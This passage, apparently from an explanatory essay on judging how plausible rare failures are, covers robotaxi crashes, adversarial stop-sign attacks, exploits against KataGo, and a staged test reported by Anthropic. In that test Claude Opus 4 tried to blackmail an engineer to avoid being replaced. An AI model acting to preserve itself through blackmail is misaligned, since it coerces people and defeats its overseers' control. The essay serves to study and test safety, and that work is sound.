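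This calculation measures time from when the pedestrian lands in front of the robotaxi. A careful driver who saw her in the road, or saw the other car hit her, might have braked before then. At 30 km/h, each second of earlier warning adds about 8 metres to the distance available for stopping. Whether the impact was preventable therefore depends on what the robotaxi could have detected before the pedestrian entered its lane, and on whether a good driver would have slowed down then.

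The decision to pull over is much harder to excuse. The car was already stationary, so it could have avoided dragging her by staying where it was, without fast reactions or strong brakes. If testers applied the method of Nishiyama and colleagues and rewound events to the moment before the car moved off, almost any policy that waited would pass. The failure was clearly avoidable, even though the events that led up to it were improbable.

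Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, since a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another collision. Regulation No. 157 lists the hard shoulder and the area beside the road among the places where a system may stop. But pulling over is dangerous if someone may be under the car, so there is good reason for the car to stay still when its software cannot rule this out.

The original version of the regulation, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, required the vehicle to come to a standstill after any detectable collision. The 2023 version requires a response to any collision that a competent and careful driver could be expected to recognise and for which national traffic rules require a response. It gives coming to a standstill only as an example of a response. Neither version specifies when the vehicle may move again. The robotaxi did stop before it dragged the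 pedestrian, so a tester who checked only whether it came to a standstill would have missed the failure.

The crash also shows how much the plausibility of an event depends on how it is described. "Another car throws a pedestrian in front of the robotaxi" is very rare, but "a person is under the car after a collision" is less rare because it includes people who trip, fall off a bicycle or run into the road. The second description covers the whole failure mode, so a developer who found the first case in simulation and dismissed it as far-fetched would have left the car unprepared for the other cases too.

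Regulation No. 157 recognises that a system may be unable to avoid collisions outside the conditions the regulation lists. Even then, the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change how it controls the car.

### One cause, many cars

Estimates of how often a car will fail usually cover one car at a time. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and a number of Waymo robotaxis stopped in the streets. On any given day, a single car is unlikely to meet a dark traffic light. But during a power cut, all the Waymo cars in the area meet them at about the same time, and they all run the same software.

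Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of getting stuck in traffic. On average, one car gets stuck every ten days. If the failures are independent, five or more cars will get stuck on the same day about once in 13 million days. Now suppose cars get stuck only during power cuts, which happen once in 1,000 days and stop a tenth of the fleet. The chance for each car is still 1 in 10,000 per day, but each power cut stops 100 cars at once.

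The average number of stuck cars is the same in both cases, but 100 cars stuck at once may block junctions and delay ambulances, while a single one is only a nuisance. If the company relies on remote staff to help stuck cars, it may have enough people for one or two requests at a time but far too few for 100, and the extra delay would keep the streets blocked for longer. Tests of a single car would not reveal this problem, even if they included a dark traffic light.

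Human drivers can also react badly to the same condition, such as fog or ice, but they differ in experience and caution, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake. Approval carries a similar risk because, under Regulation No. 157, an authority approves a type of vehicle rather than each car. If the authority wrongly accepts that a situation is unpreventable, every car of that type may fail in it.

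A power cut is also foreseeable, even though a test based on ordinary traffic records might contain few examples. Regulation No. 157 treats road works, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry as events that nobody can predict individually but that are very likely to happen. A developer could make a similar list of events that affect a whole city and ask how many cars each would stop.

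### Crash rates and the wider UN rules

Developers have a good reply to arguments about unusual crashes: the total number of crashes matters more. Waymo has published comparisons in which its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. These comparisons include crashes whether or not anyone foresaw them, so they do not depend on a judgement of plausibility. If the comparisons are fair, robotaxis could reduce injuries in a city even if they sometimes crash in ways that no human would.

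This reply is strongest for crashes that happen often enough to be measured. The crash rate is little help in judging a failure that has not happened yet, and a change to the software may make past figures less relevant. The rate can also omit harm that does not involve a crash, such as an ambulance delayed by stationary cars. A low rate does not excuse a defect that is easy to correct, so a fleet much safer than human drivers could still need a rule against moving off when someone may be underneath the car.

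The UN's newer rules rely less on deciding in advance which crashes count as reasonably foreseeable. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that countries adopted identical rules under two existing agreements. One of these lets a manufacturer in a participating country sell its vehicles in the others without further checks, but the United States, Canada and China do not belong to it.

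The new regulation will be numbered 185, according to the vehicle-rules database GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It had not taken effect as of early October 2026, and a UN official expected it to do so in January 2027. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation FIA, welcomes the rules but calls them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

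In session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the working group, explained the change of approach. The representative said the drafts relied less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case (a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough), and monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in use. Manufacturers will still have to judge which situations are plausible when they write the safety case, but reports from the road can show those judgments to be wrong, as recordings of real flights did with TCAS.

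## Altered stop signs: whether an attack works on the road

Asking what a manufacturer could reasonably foresee works better for accidental crashes than for failures that someone causes on purpose, because an attacker may be able to easily set up a situation that ordinary traffic would never produce. In 2017 researchers publicly disagreed about one such failure, in which a car's software misreads an altered stop sign. A group at the University of Illinois found that the alterations worked only from certain distances, and suggested that makers of self-driving cars might not need to worry about them. Other researchers soon produced alterations that worked from many distances.

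### The first road test

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine learning system get it wrong. In images the changes can be too small for people to notice. By 2016 researchers knew that some altered images still fooled a network after being printed and photographed, but they had taken those photographs from close up. A camera in a moving car sees a sign from many distances and angles. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this variation would defeat the attack.

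They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped the pictures to the sign and altered them with three standard methods. They designed the alterations on 100 signs to fool a detector, which finds the objects in a scene and labels each one. On 30 others they tried to fool a classifier, which gives a single label to a whole image. They then printed all the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to viewing a real sign from a few metres away. A widely used detector called YOLO recognised these shares of the printed signs:

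| Printed signs | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| First 100, unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered against the detector, one step | 57% | 29% |
| Altered against the detector, repeated steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered against the detector, L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |
| Other 30, unaltered | 67% | 30% |
| Altered against the classifier, one step | 47% | 7% |
| Altered against the classifier, repeated steps | 40% | 20% |
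| Altered against the classifier, L-BFGS | 67% | 34% |

The repeated-steps attack on the detector more than halved the detection rate from close up but had almost no effect from further away. However, YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so an attack could not lower detection much further. One of the attacks on the classifier became stronger with distance, cutting detection at 1.5 metres from nine of 30 signs to two. Lu and colleagues think this is because its coarser pattern was easier to see from far away. Each attack seemed to work best at the distance that suited its pattern.

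Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. On one approach, the detector mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames but recognised it in all the others. Otherwise, its results for altered and unaltered prints were similar. They concluded that a majority vote over recent frames could protect a car.

Voting works well against random errors. If a detector has an independent 30% chance of misreading each frame, the majority of 15 frames will be wrong only about 5% of the time. But Lu and colleagues themselves observed that a detector's natural errors are fairly random, while an alteration's effects are fairly consistent. Voting doesn't help if the alteration fools the detector in most frames, so their argument depended on alterations failing from most distances.

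The paper's text was more careful than its title. It raised the question of whether anyone could construct alterations that worked under most viewing conditions. If no one could, according to the paper, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

### Searching over a range of views

OpenAI published a reply, *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), about a week later, on 17 July 2017. Athalye agreed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. He had altered a picture of a cat so that a classifier labelled it a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the correct label. He then searched for alterations while randomly rescaling, rotating and shifting the picture, and the resulting pictures still fooled the classifier under those changes.

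Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the method in full. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one and y the wrong label that the attacker wants. T is a distribution of views, and each view t changes the image as a different distance, angle or light would. The search looks for the x′ that maximises

E_{t∼T} [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

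The first term is the log probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label, averaged over all the views. The second penalises visible differences d between the altered and original images, with a weight λ that the attacker picks.

Suppose there are ten equally likely views and two equally visible alterations. The first alteration gives the wrong label a probability of 99% from one view and 1% from each of the other nine, while the second gives it 70% from all ten. A search that uses only that one view will choose the first alteration. Averaged over the ten views, the first term is about −4.1 for the first alteration and −0.36 for the second, so the new search will choose the second.

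Athalye and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 images, and on average the classifier gave the attacker's label in 96.4% of randomly chosen views. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two. The attack worked less well on a printed baseball, which the classifier labelled espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in ten. Attacks that had to work across a wider range of views generally required more visible changes to the object.

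Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put stickers on a real stop sign. They designed the stickers using real photographs from different distances and angles, combined with simulated changes, and limited them to patches that looked like graffiti, which people tend to ignore. With a stationary camera, a classifier trained on American signs read the stop sign as a particular speed limit from all 15 positions they tried. From a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, it did so in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, was fooled in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames sampled from the moving car. A majority vote over frames would have given the wrong answer in both drives.

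These tests favoured the attackers, who had built both classifiers and had full access to them. In some images, the wrong label also scored only slightly higher than the correct one. From one close, sharp angle, the first classifier gave the wrong label 37% and the correct label 31%.

These results did not contradict Lu and colleagues' measurements, since the alterations they tested were fragile. But all three of their methods computed each alteration for a single picture, so an alteration could survive a change of view only by luck. The probability that their search would detect such robust alterations if they existed, called d in the first section, was therefore close to zero, and finding none was almost no evidence that none existed. The later researchers searched for alterations that worked under realistic viewing conditions and found them within weeks or months.

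Developers can restrict their own searches in the same way. Any failure they find will then be more plausible, and finding none will be better evidence of safety. This works only if the restriction matches real conditions. Lu and colleagues soon pointed out a condition that Eykholt and colleagues had left out.

### Classifiers and detectors

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the pictures and videos of the stickered signs (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detectors recognised these signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues give no detection rates and say the effect was too strong to need significance testing.

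They attributed the difference to how Eykholt and colleagues had prepared the images. Those researchers had cropped each image to the sign by hand before giving it to the classifier. On the road, a detector has to find the sign itself, and the box it draws is seldom exact, so the pattern's size and position inside the box vary. The classifiers also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, while each YOLO prediction uses an area of at least 64 by 64. An attacker may need to change fewer pixels to fool a system that uses such small images.

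Eykholt and colleagues later tested looser, partly random crops. The share of images given the attacker's chosen label fell to 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other. But the classifiers still mislabeled 90% and 100% of the images, respectively, so exact cropping can explain only part of the attack's original success.

Lu and colleagues were right that fooling a classifier does not show that an attack would work on a car. But their new test had the same weakness as their first one. Eykholt and colleagues had designed the stickers to fool classifiers, so the stickers' failure against detectors was little evidence of what a search aimed at detectors would find. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown that a physical object could fool detectors, not that detectors were immune.

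That was no longer true by December. Lu, Sibai and Fabry, who had all been among the original sceptics, fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). They also did so with physical objects, though these needed large alterations, and they called the existence of such examples surprising. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the sticker method and made a detector overlook a stop sign, after the earlier kind of alteration had proved insufficient. *ShapeShifter* (2018) also fooled Faster R-CNN, but with alterations so obvious that a person would probably notice them.

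*ShapeShifter* also includes photographs of stop signs that the detector failed to recognise even though nobody had designed them to fool a machine. Some had graffiti or stickers, some were in another language, and weather had obscured others, but people would have recognised them all. Such signs are common enough to appear in a standard collection of photographs. A developer who dismissed the altered signs because they require an attacker might overlook ordinary failures with a similar cause.

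### Whether an attacker would bother

An attack that works may still be implausible if the attacker has an easier way to do the same thing. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues made this argument about research on defences against small alterations in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, had helped to invent the one-step method that Lu and colleagues used in their first test.

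Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. This requires no knowledge of machine learning, and cars will miss a sign lying on the ground whatever the light or viewing angle. Designing a subtle alteration takes expertise and effort, and the alteration may not work on a particular car's software. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system that an attacker could defeat only with an undetectable alteration and found no convincing example.

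They do not conclude that missed stop signs are harmless. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack signs they should have, pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them, and detectors miss some ordinary signs. Designers therefore have to make cars that can cope with a missing or misread sign even if nobody tampers with signs. A subtle alteration adds little danger for a car that can do this, and a car that can't is unsafe without any attacker.

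Protection against subtle alterations can make a car less safe if it reduces the car's accuracy on ordinary signs. Suppose it raises the share of ordinary stop signs that a car misses from 1 to 2 in 10,000. A fleet that passes a million ordinary stop signs a day would miss 100 more each day to protect against an attack that may never happen.

The weak point in this argument is that the simpler methods do not have quite the same effect. A fallen sign misleads people as well as machines, so somebody will probably report it, but a sign with a few stickers just looks vandalized and may stay up for weeks while only machines misread it. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable alteration may last longer or make it easier for the attacker to deny responsibility, but they do not think an attack must therefore be undetectable.

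The argument also depends on what the attacker wants. Spammers, malware writers and people who stream pirated boxing matches have good reasons to fool automated filters, and they do so with large, obvious changes. An opponent who wants to win a board game within the rules has no easy alternative comparable to knocking over a stop sign, and may have to steer the program into odd positions. Developers need to compare the attacker's options in each setting before they dismiss a method as too much trouble.

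### Tests on production cars

Many new cars have cameras that read road signs and display them to the driver. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on such a commercial system. Researchers did not know how many other cars such attacks would fool until Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular models from 2023 and 2024. They presented the results at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

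One of the cars recognised stop signs, two recognised speed limits and one recognised both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. Wang and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks designed to hide a sign from a detector. They could not see the carmakers' software, so they computed each attack on two publicly available detectors and hoped it would also work on the cars. This made 30 combinations, and they drove past each altered sign three times.

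The attack failed every time in 28 of the combinations and succeeded every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks carried over to unfamiliar detectors. Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car, but neither method could hide a speed limit sign from it. Another attack had fooled an unidentified commercial car in its original paper but fooled none of the four cars tested here.

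The overall rate understates what an attacker could do. Someone who rented the vulnerable car model could try all six altered stop signs and keep one that worked. By that measure, the attacks reliably defeated one of the five pairs of car and sign. Wang and colleagues reported the problem to the manufacturer.

Three runs per combination are also too few to rule out occasional success, since three failures out of three are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 60%. All the drives took place at 5 miles per hour, on sunny afternoons, on the roof of a car park.

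Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks usually failed because the cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work during every period long enough for the car to memorise the sign, whereas an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to work during only one such period.

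If there are m such periods and the attack succeeds in period j with probability f_j, independently of the others, the chances are

P(sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m).

If an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding in each of five periods, it has about a 3% chance of hiding a sign and about a 97% chance of creating a false one. Wang and colleagues used such formulas to reassess the three hiding attacks under the best conditions for the attacker, with full access to the detector. The attacks had succeeded in 57%, 87% and 48% of frames on average. Allowing for memory reduced the estimated success rates to 7%, 45% and 5%.

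These estimates may be too low because the formula multiplies the probabilities as if the periods were independent. Lu and colleagues noticed in 2017 that an alteration's effects are consistent from frame to frame. If an attack with a 50% chance in each of five periods succeeded in either all of them or none, it would hide the sign 50% of the time, rather than the 3% the formula gives.

The slow driving may have affected the results too. A car covers 30 metres in about 13 seconds at 5 miles per hour and in just over 2 seconds at 30. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign, and the attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, the formula gives the attack a 24% chance of succeeding at the lower speed and 79% at the higher one. An attack that failed in the car park could therefore be more dangerous on a normal road.

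Memory also cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car that the attacks fooled remembers stop signs and the one car without this kind of memory was never fooled. Wang and colleagues do not know why some systems resisted the attacks and another did not. The commercial software may differ too much from the public detectors they used to compute the alterations.

They tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the 6.67% does not cover false signs, which the cars' memory should make easier to create. They estimated that one method that can do both would succeed against unfamiliar detectors 12% of the time when hiding a stop sign and 64% of the time when creating one. The systems they tested only inform the driver, who can still see the road, so the results do not show how a robotaxi would respond.

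The three attacks date from 2018 to 2022, before researchers knew that production cars remember signs in this way. Researchers have continued to develop attacks, including those in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *The Outline of Deception* (2025). An attacker who knows about the memory can include it in the search, as Athalye and colleagues did with changes of view. The failure of the older attacks is therefore weak evidence that a new one would fail.

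## KataGo: defeats in positions that ordinary play does not produce

An opponent in Go can only make legal moves, unlike someone who tampers with a road sign. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that legal moves were enough to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. They trained a second program, the adversary, purely to win against KataGo. The adversary won almost every game, although human amateurs could beat it.

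In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it.

KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, the technique from the ACAS X tests, to examine how the game might continue. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human with more than 128 visits per move.

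### Training an opponent for one program

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The adversary started from a random network and learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo. When it searched, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network on the position. Its only special access was the ability to run that network on any position, and the attack did not use the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has the same access.

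An untrained adversary that played only the strongest version of KataGo would lose every game and learn little, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions and moved it to a stronger one each time it was winning often enough. Once it could beat the strongest version playing without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search.

Wang and colleagues wanted an adversary that beat KataGo but lost to players whom KataGo could easily beat, because a program that simply played better Go would have beaten KataGo without revealing any particular weakness. They also tracked the computing used, measured in days of work by one V100 graphics processor. KataGo's training had taken at least 15,881 of these days.

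### Wins that depended on the scoring

The first adversary took 20.4 days to train, or 0.13% of KataGo's total, and won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It secured one corner and left a few stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game.

The researchers used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a computer Go convention that scores the board as it stands. KataGo got no points for areas that contained stray enemy stones, so it lost. It passed and lost in 247 of the 250 games the researchers analysed. After its last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted an average lead of about 135 points. One move later, it lost by an average of 86 points.

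Human players would have scored these games differently. At the end of a game, they agree on which stones are dead (unable to escape capture) and remove them before counting. The stray stones would have come off the board, and KataGo would have been far ahead. Some people therefore suspected that KataGo passed early because its developers had designed it to play as humans do.

Wang and colleagues reject that explanation. They had switched off the optional features that make KataGo play more like a human, and the network receives the scoring rules as input. KataGo's developer, David Wu, told them that similar rules had applied in between a few per cent and 20% of its training games. KataGo had therefore made a real mistake under rules it had been trained on.

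But the objection was a good reason not to read much into the result. A person playing under human rules could not have won this way, and the adversary stopped winning once KataGo had 32 visits per move, well below what it needs to surpass humans. In an online discussion, Tony Wang wrote that the team was working on attacks that needed "no weird rule technicalities", and that early results suggested a more general problem.

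As in the dispute over altered stop signs, the researchers answered the critics by searching again under the conditions the critics cared about. They changed KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might still affect the result. The modified program was nearly as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it with 2,048 visits each. The first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the modified version, so the researchers trained a new one against it.

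### Capturing a ring of stones

The second adversary won by capturing a large group of stones, which counts under any scoring convention. It had trained against the modified KataGo, but it also beat the original:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so more search is not a practical solution. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move every time in five positions from games it had lost with a million.

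The attack begins with a small group of the adversary's stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group, and its stones gradually join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, often over more than 100 moves, and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often doesn't drop until one move before the capture. In one game the researchers analysed in detail, a person who had played for a few months might have seen how to save the ring.

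Wu suggests that KataGo's network adds up a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information may circulate, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly and the group looks very safe. The researchers tested whether the ring was responsible by changing the colour of one stone to break it. In one position from a real game, this changed the score by at most one point and left the best moves the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

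The second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, which is 14% of the compute used to train KataGo and about 109 times as much as the first adversary took. The search found the passing mistake first because it took much less compute to learn, and the researchers had to block it before the search found the more serious one. So after the first result, a defender of KataGo would have been wrong to infer that there was probably nothing worse to find just because a determined search had found only an artificial failure.

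Blocking it also created a new weakness. In some Go stand-offs, the side that moves first loses its stones, so neither player should move there. Because the modified KataGo could not pass, it sometimes had to move first. Another adversary learned to set up these stand-offs and consistently beat the modified program, but it lost to the original KataGo.

### Other programs and a human player

Without any further training, the second adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that play better than humans. The adversary was still predicting their moves with KataGo's network, so their replies often differed from the ones it had planned for. The low win rates may therefore make both programs look safer than they are.

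Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. He played without help from a computer and could adapt to his opponent. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program available on the KGS Go server at the time. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He defeated KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

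Other people have since reproduced the attack. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the programs vulnerable to it. The attack's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo were therefore due to its poor fit to those programs, which an attacker could improve.

The adversary itself plays badly. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it as both black and white. It was open to the public on KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and received a beginner's ranking.

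### Why the positions were rare

Large rings are very uncommon in normal play, and Wang and colleagues did not know about the weakness until they had trained the second adversary. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many amateurs and professionals used it for practice and analysis, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited either of its weaknesses before.

The chance that KataGo loses because of a ring is

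P(loss) = P(ring) × P(loss | ring),

where the first factor is the chance that a vulnerable ring arises and the second is the chance that KataGo then loses because of it. Suppose that such a ring arises in one ordinary game in 1,000 and costs KataGo the game half the time. It then loses 0.05% of its games this way. Correcting the flaw would raise its win rate against an otherwise equal opponent from 50% to about 50.05%, and testers would need about four million games to detect the difference reliably.

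The first factor depends heavily on KataGo's opponent, while the second depends mainly on KataGo. The researchers examined ten games that the adversary had lost and found that it had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in every one. An opponent who wants a ring can evidently build one in almost every game, so a failure that would make KataGo lose one ordinary game in 2,000 can make it lose nearly every game against this adversary. The failure's low frequency in ordinary play shows only that ordinary opponents have no reason to build rings.

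There was some reason to expect self-play to expose the problem, because in idealised versions the players provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues also expected KataGo's training to have already removed any weakness that was easy to find.

Both sides in self-play have the same blind spot. If one copy of KataGo builds a vulnerable ring, the other copy probably also evaluates it as safe and does not try to capture it. The player who made the mistake then often wins anyway, and the network learns little from the game. If one in 1,000 of KataGo's 56.6 million training games had contained a vulnerable ring, there would have been about 57,000 examples, so a lack of opponents who attacked rings may have been a bigger problem than a lack of rings.

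### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began trying to fix its weakness to ring attacks by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where one was under way. By May 2023, the second adversary won none of 400 games against the new version playing with 1,600 visits per move. But after another 1,155 days of training, the adversary won 47% of its games against that version playing with 4,096 visits per move.

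Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. One was the developers' own approach, as they added more positions to the training. For another, the researchers trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo learned to resist each new version of the attack before the adversary looked for the next. They also built a new program with a different kind of network. They then trained fresh adversaries against the defended programs:

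| Defended program | Attack | Adversary's total training, as a share of the defended program's | Adversary's wins (visits per move of the defended program) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 6% | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 9% | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round's adversary | 26% | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
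| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 5% | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| New program with a vision transformer | Ring | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

Each defence worked well against attacks that the program had already encountered. After the developers added positions from the first two attacks in the table to KataGo's training, those adversaries' win rates fell to 3% and 0% under the same conditions. But the adversary in the third row, which Tseng and colleagues trained after the repair, won most of its games with a ring of a slightly different shape, which a human player can handle about as easily as the earlier ones. If the developers had tested the repair only against the first two adversaries, they would have concluded that KataGo was safe.

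The gift attack is a different failure mode. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids this. The mistake is hard to explain because KataGo's network receives information about which moves that rule forbids. The attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more.

The vulnerable programs appear to use convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbouring areas and may therefore have trouble recognising a large ring. The new network, a vision transformer, can relate distant parts of the board more directly, so it provided a test of this explanation. The transformer program reached roughly the level of the best human players, but the original adversary won 2.5% of games against it without retraining, and a retrained one won 78%. The 467% in the table is so high because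 the transformer program itself had little training.

Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect self-play. *Beyond the Board*, the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI's summary of the work, also mentions the strategic dynamics of Go as a possible cause.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary that beat the nine-round version with 512 visits made little progress against it with 4,096, even after 1,401 days of training in total. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think it may be possible to defend a Go program fully by training it against enough attacks, if researchers can find those attacks with less computing. In May 2024 KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks. The researchers did not attack these, so the table does not show how vulnerable they are.

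They also proposed a standard that resembles the "competent and careful" driver in UN Regulation No. 157. A program meets it if a reasonably skilled person could not take over at any point in a game and, without hindsight, consistently do much better. None of the defended programs met this standard, because an amateur can almost always avoid each of the blunders.

### When the weakness matters

For someone who uses KataGo to practise or to analyse ordinary games, the ring problem hardly matters. KataGo still beats every human who plays normally, and fixing a rare weakness can make a program worse at ordinary play. In the nine-round defence, 18% of KataGo's training games were against an adversary, and the original KataGo then won 66% of its games against the defended version. KataGo's developers were more cautious. A developer whose users never build rings could reasonably accept the weakness.

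But the users can change, and after the attack became public, people playing online found new kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. The developers added these to the training too, and the share of self-play games that started from special positions rose from 0.08% to a few tenths of a per cent. By then, the frequency of rings before 2022 was a poor guide to how often KataGo would meet them.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), also from FAR.AI, acknowledges that the results may not generalise beyond Go, but explains that the researchers chose Go because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit. Go programs are built to beat opponents who are trying to beat them, and they can search ahead before every move.

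Other conditions favored the attackers. The second adversary played about a million training games against copies of KataGo that did not learn from their defeats. A company that keeps its system private and watches for repeated attacks could make such practice much harder. But Pelrine's wins suggest that secrecy offers limited protection, because he learned the method from games against one program and used it to beat others.

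## Blackmail by language models in staged scenarios

Before releasing a model, AI companies try to make it misbehave. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its new language model, Claude Opus 4, had threatened in a staged test to reveal an engineer's affair to stop the engineer from replacing it. Anthropic released the model anyway, partly because it judged that such behaviour appeared only in extreme situations.

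### The test in the system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a test in which the model played an assistant at a fictional company and could read emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, included an instruction to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

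Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and as sharing its values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values. Opus 4 also attempted blackmail more often than earlier models did. Anthropic explains that the model strongly preferred to argue for its survival ethically, such as by emailing pleas to decision makers. The designers therefore limited it to two options, blackmailing the engineer or accepting its replacement.

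Anthropic concluded that the concerning behaviour it had found in Opus 4, including the blackmail, was not "a major new risk". It gave several reasons:

- The extreme actions were rare, hard to elicit, and did not seem to reflect a tendency present in ordinary use.
- The model almost always described openly what it was doing.
- It generally preferred safe behaviour, and the testers found no sign of coherent hidden goals.
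- It was bad at pursuing harmful aims by itself, and when testers told it to do harm subtly, it consistently failed to hide the harm.

According to the card, the risk might still have risen somewhat because Opus 4 was more capable than earlier models and would probably have access to more powerful tools.

The 84% figure is compatible with the card's claim that blackmail is "rare". It is the chance of blackmail once the situation has arisen, like KataGo's chance of losing once its opponent has built a ring. "Rare" refers to how often the situation arises, which the card does not estimate. The card bases this claim on how hard the testers had to work to produce the behaviour and on reviews of early use that found nothing similar.

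Anthropic has a better argument that it did not miss many subtler attempts at self-preservation. If the model often made such attempts, some should have been moderately subtle but still noticeable. The testers saw only blatant ones in dozens of task variants and dozens of hours of human review. This is a reason to think that d, the search's chance of detecting plausible failures, was reasonably high for this kind of failure. The argument assumes that a model that hides its attempts will sometimes hide them badly.

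### Sixteen models in the same position

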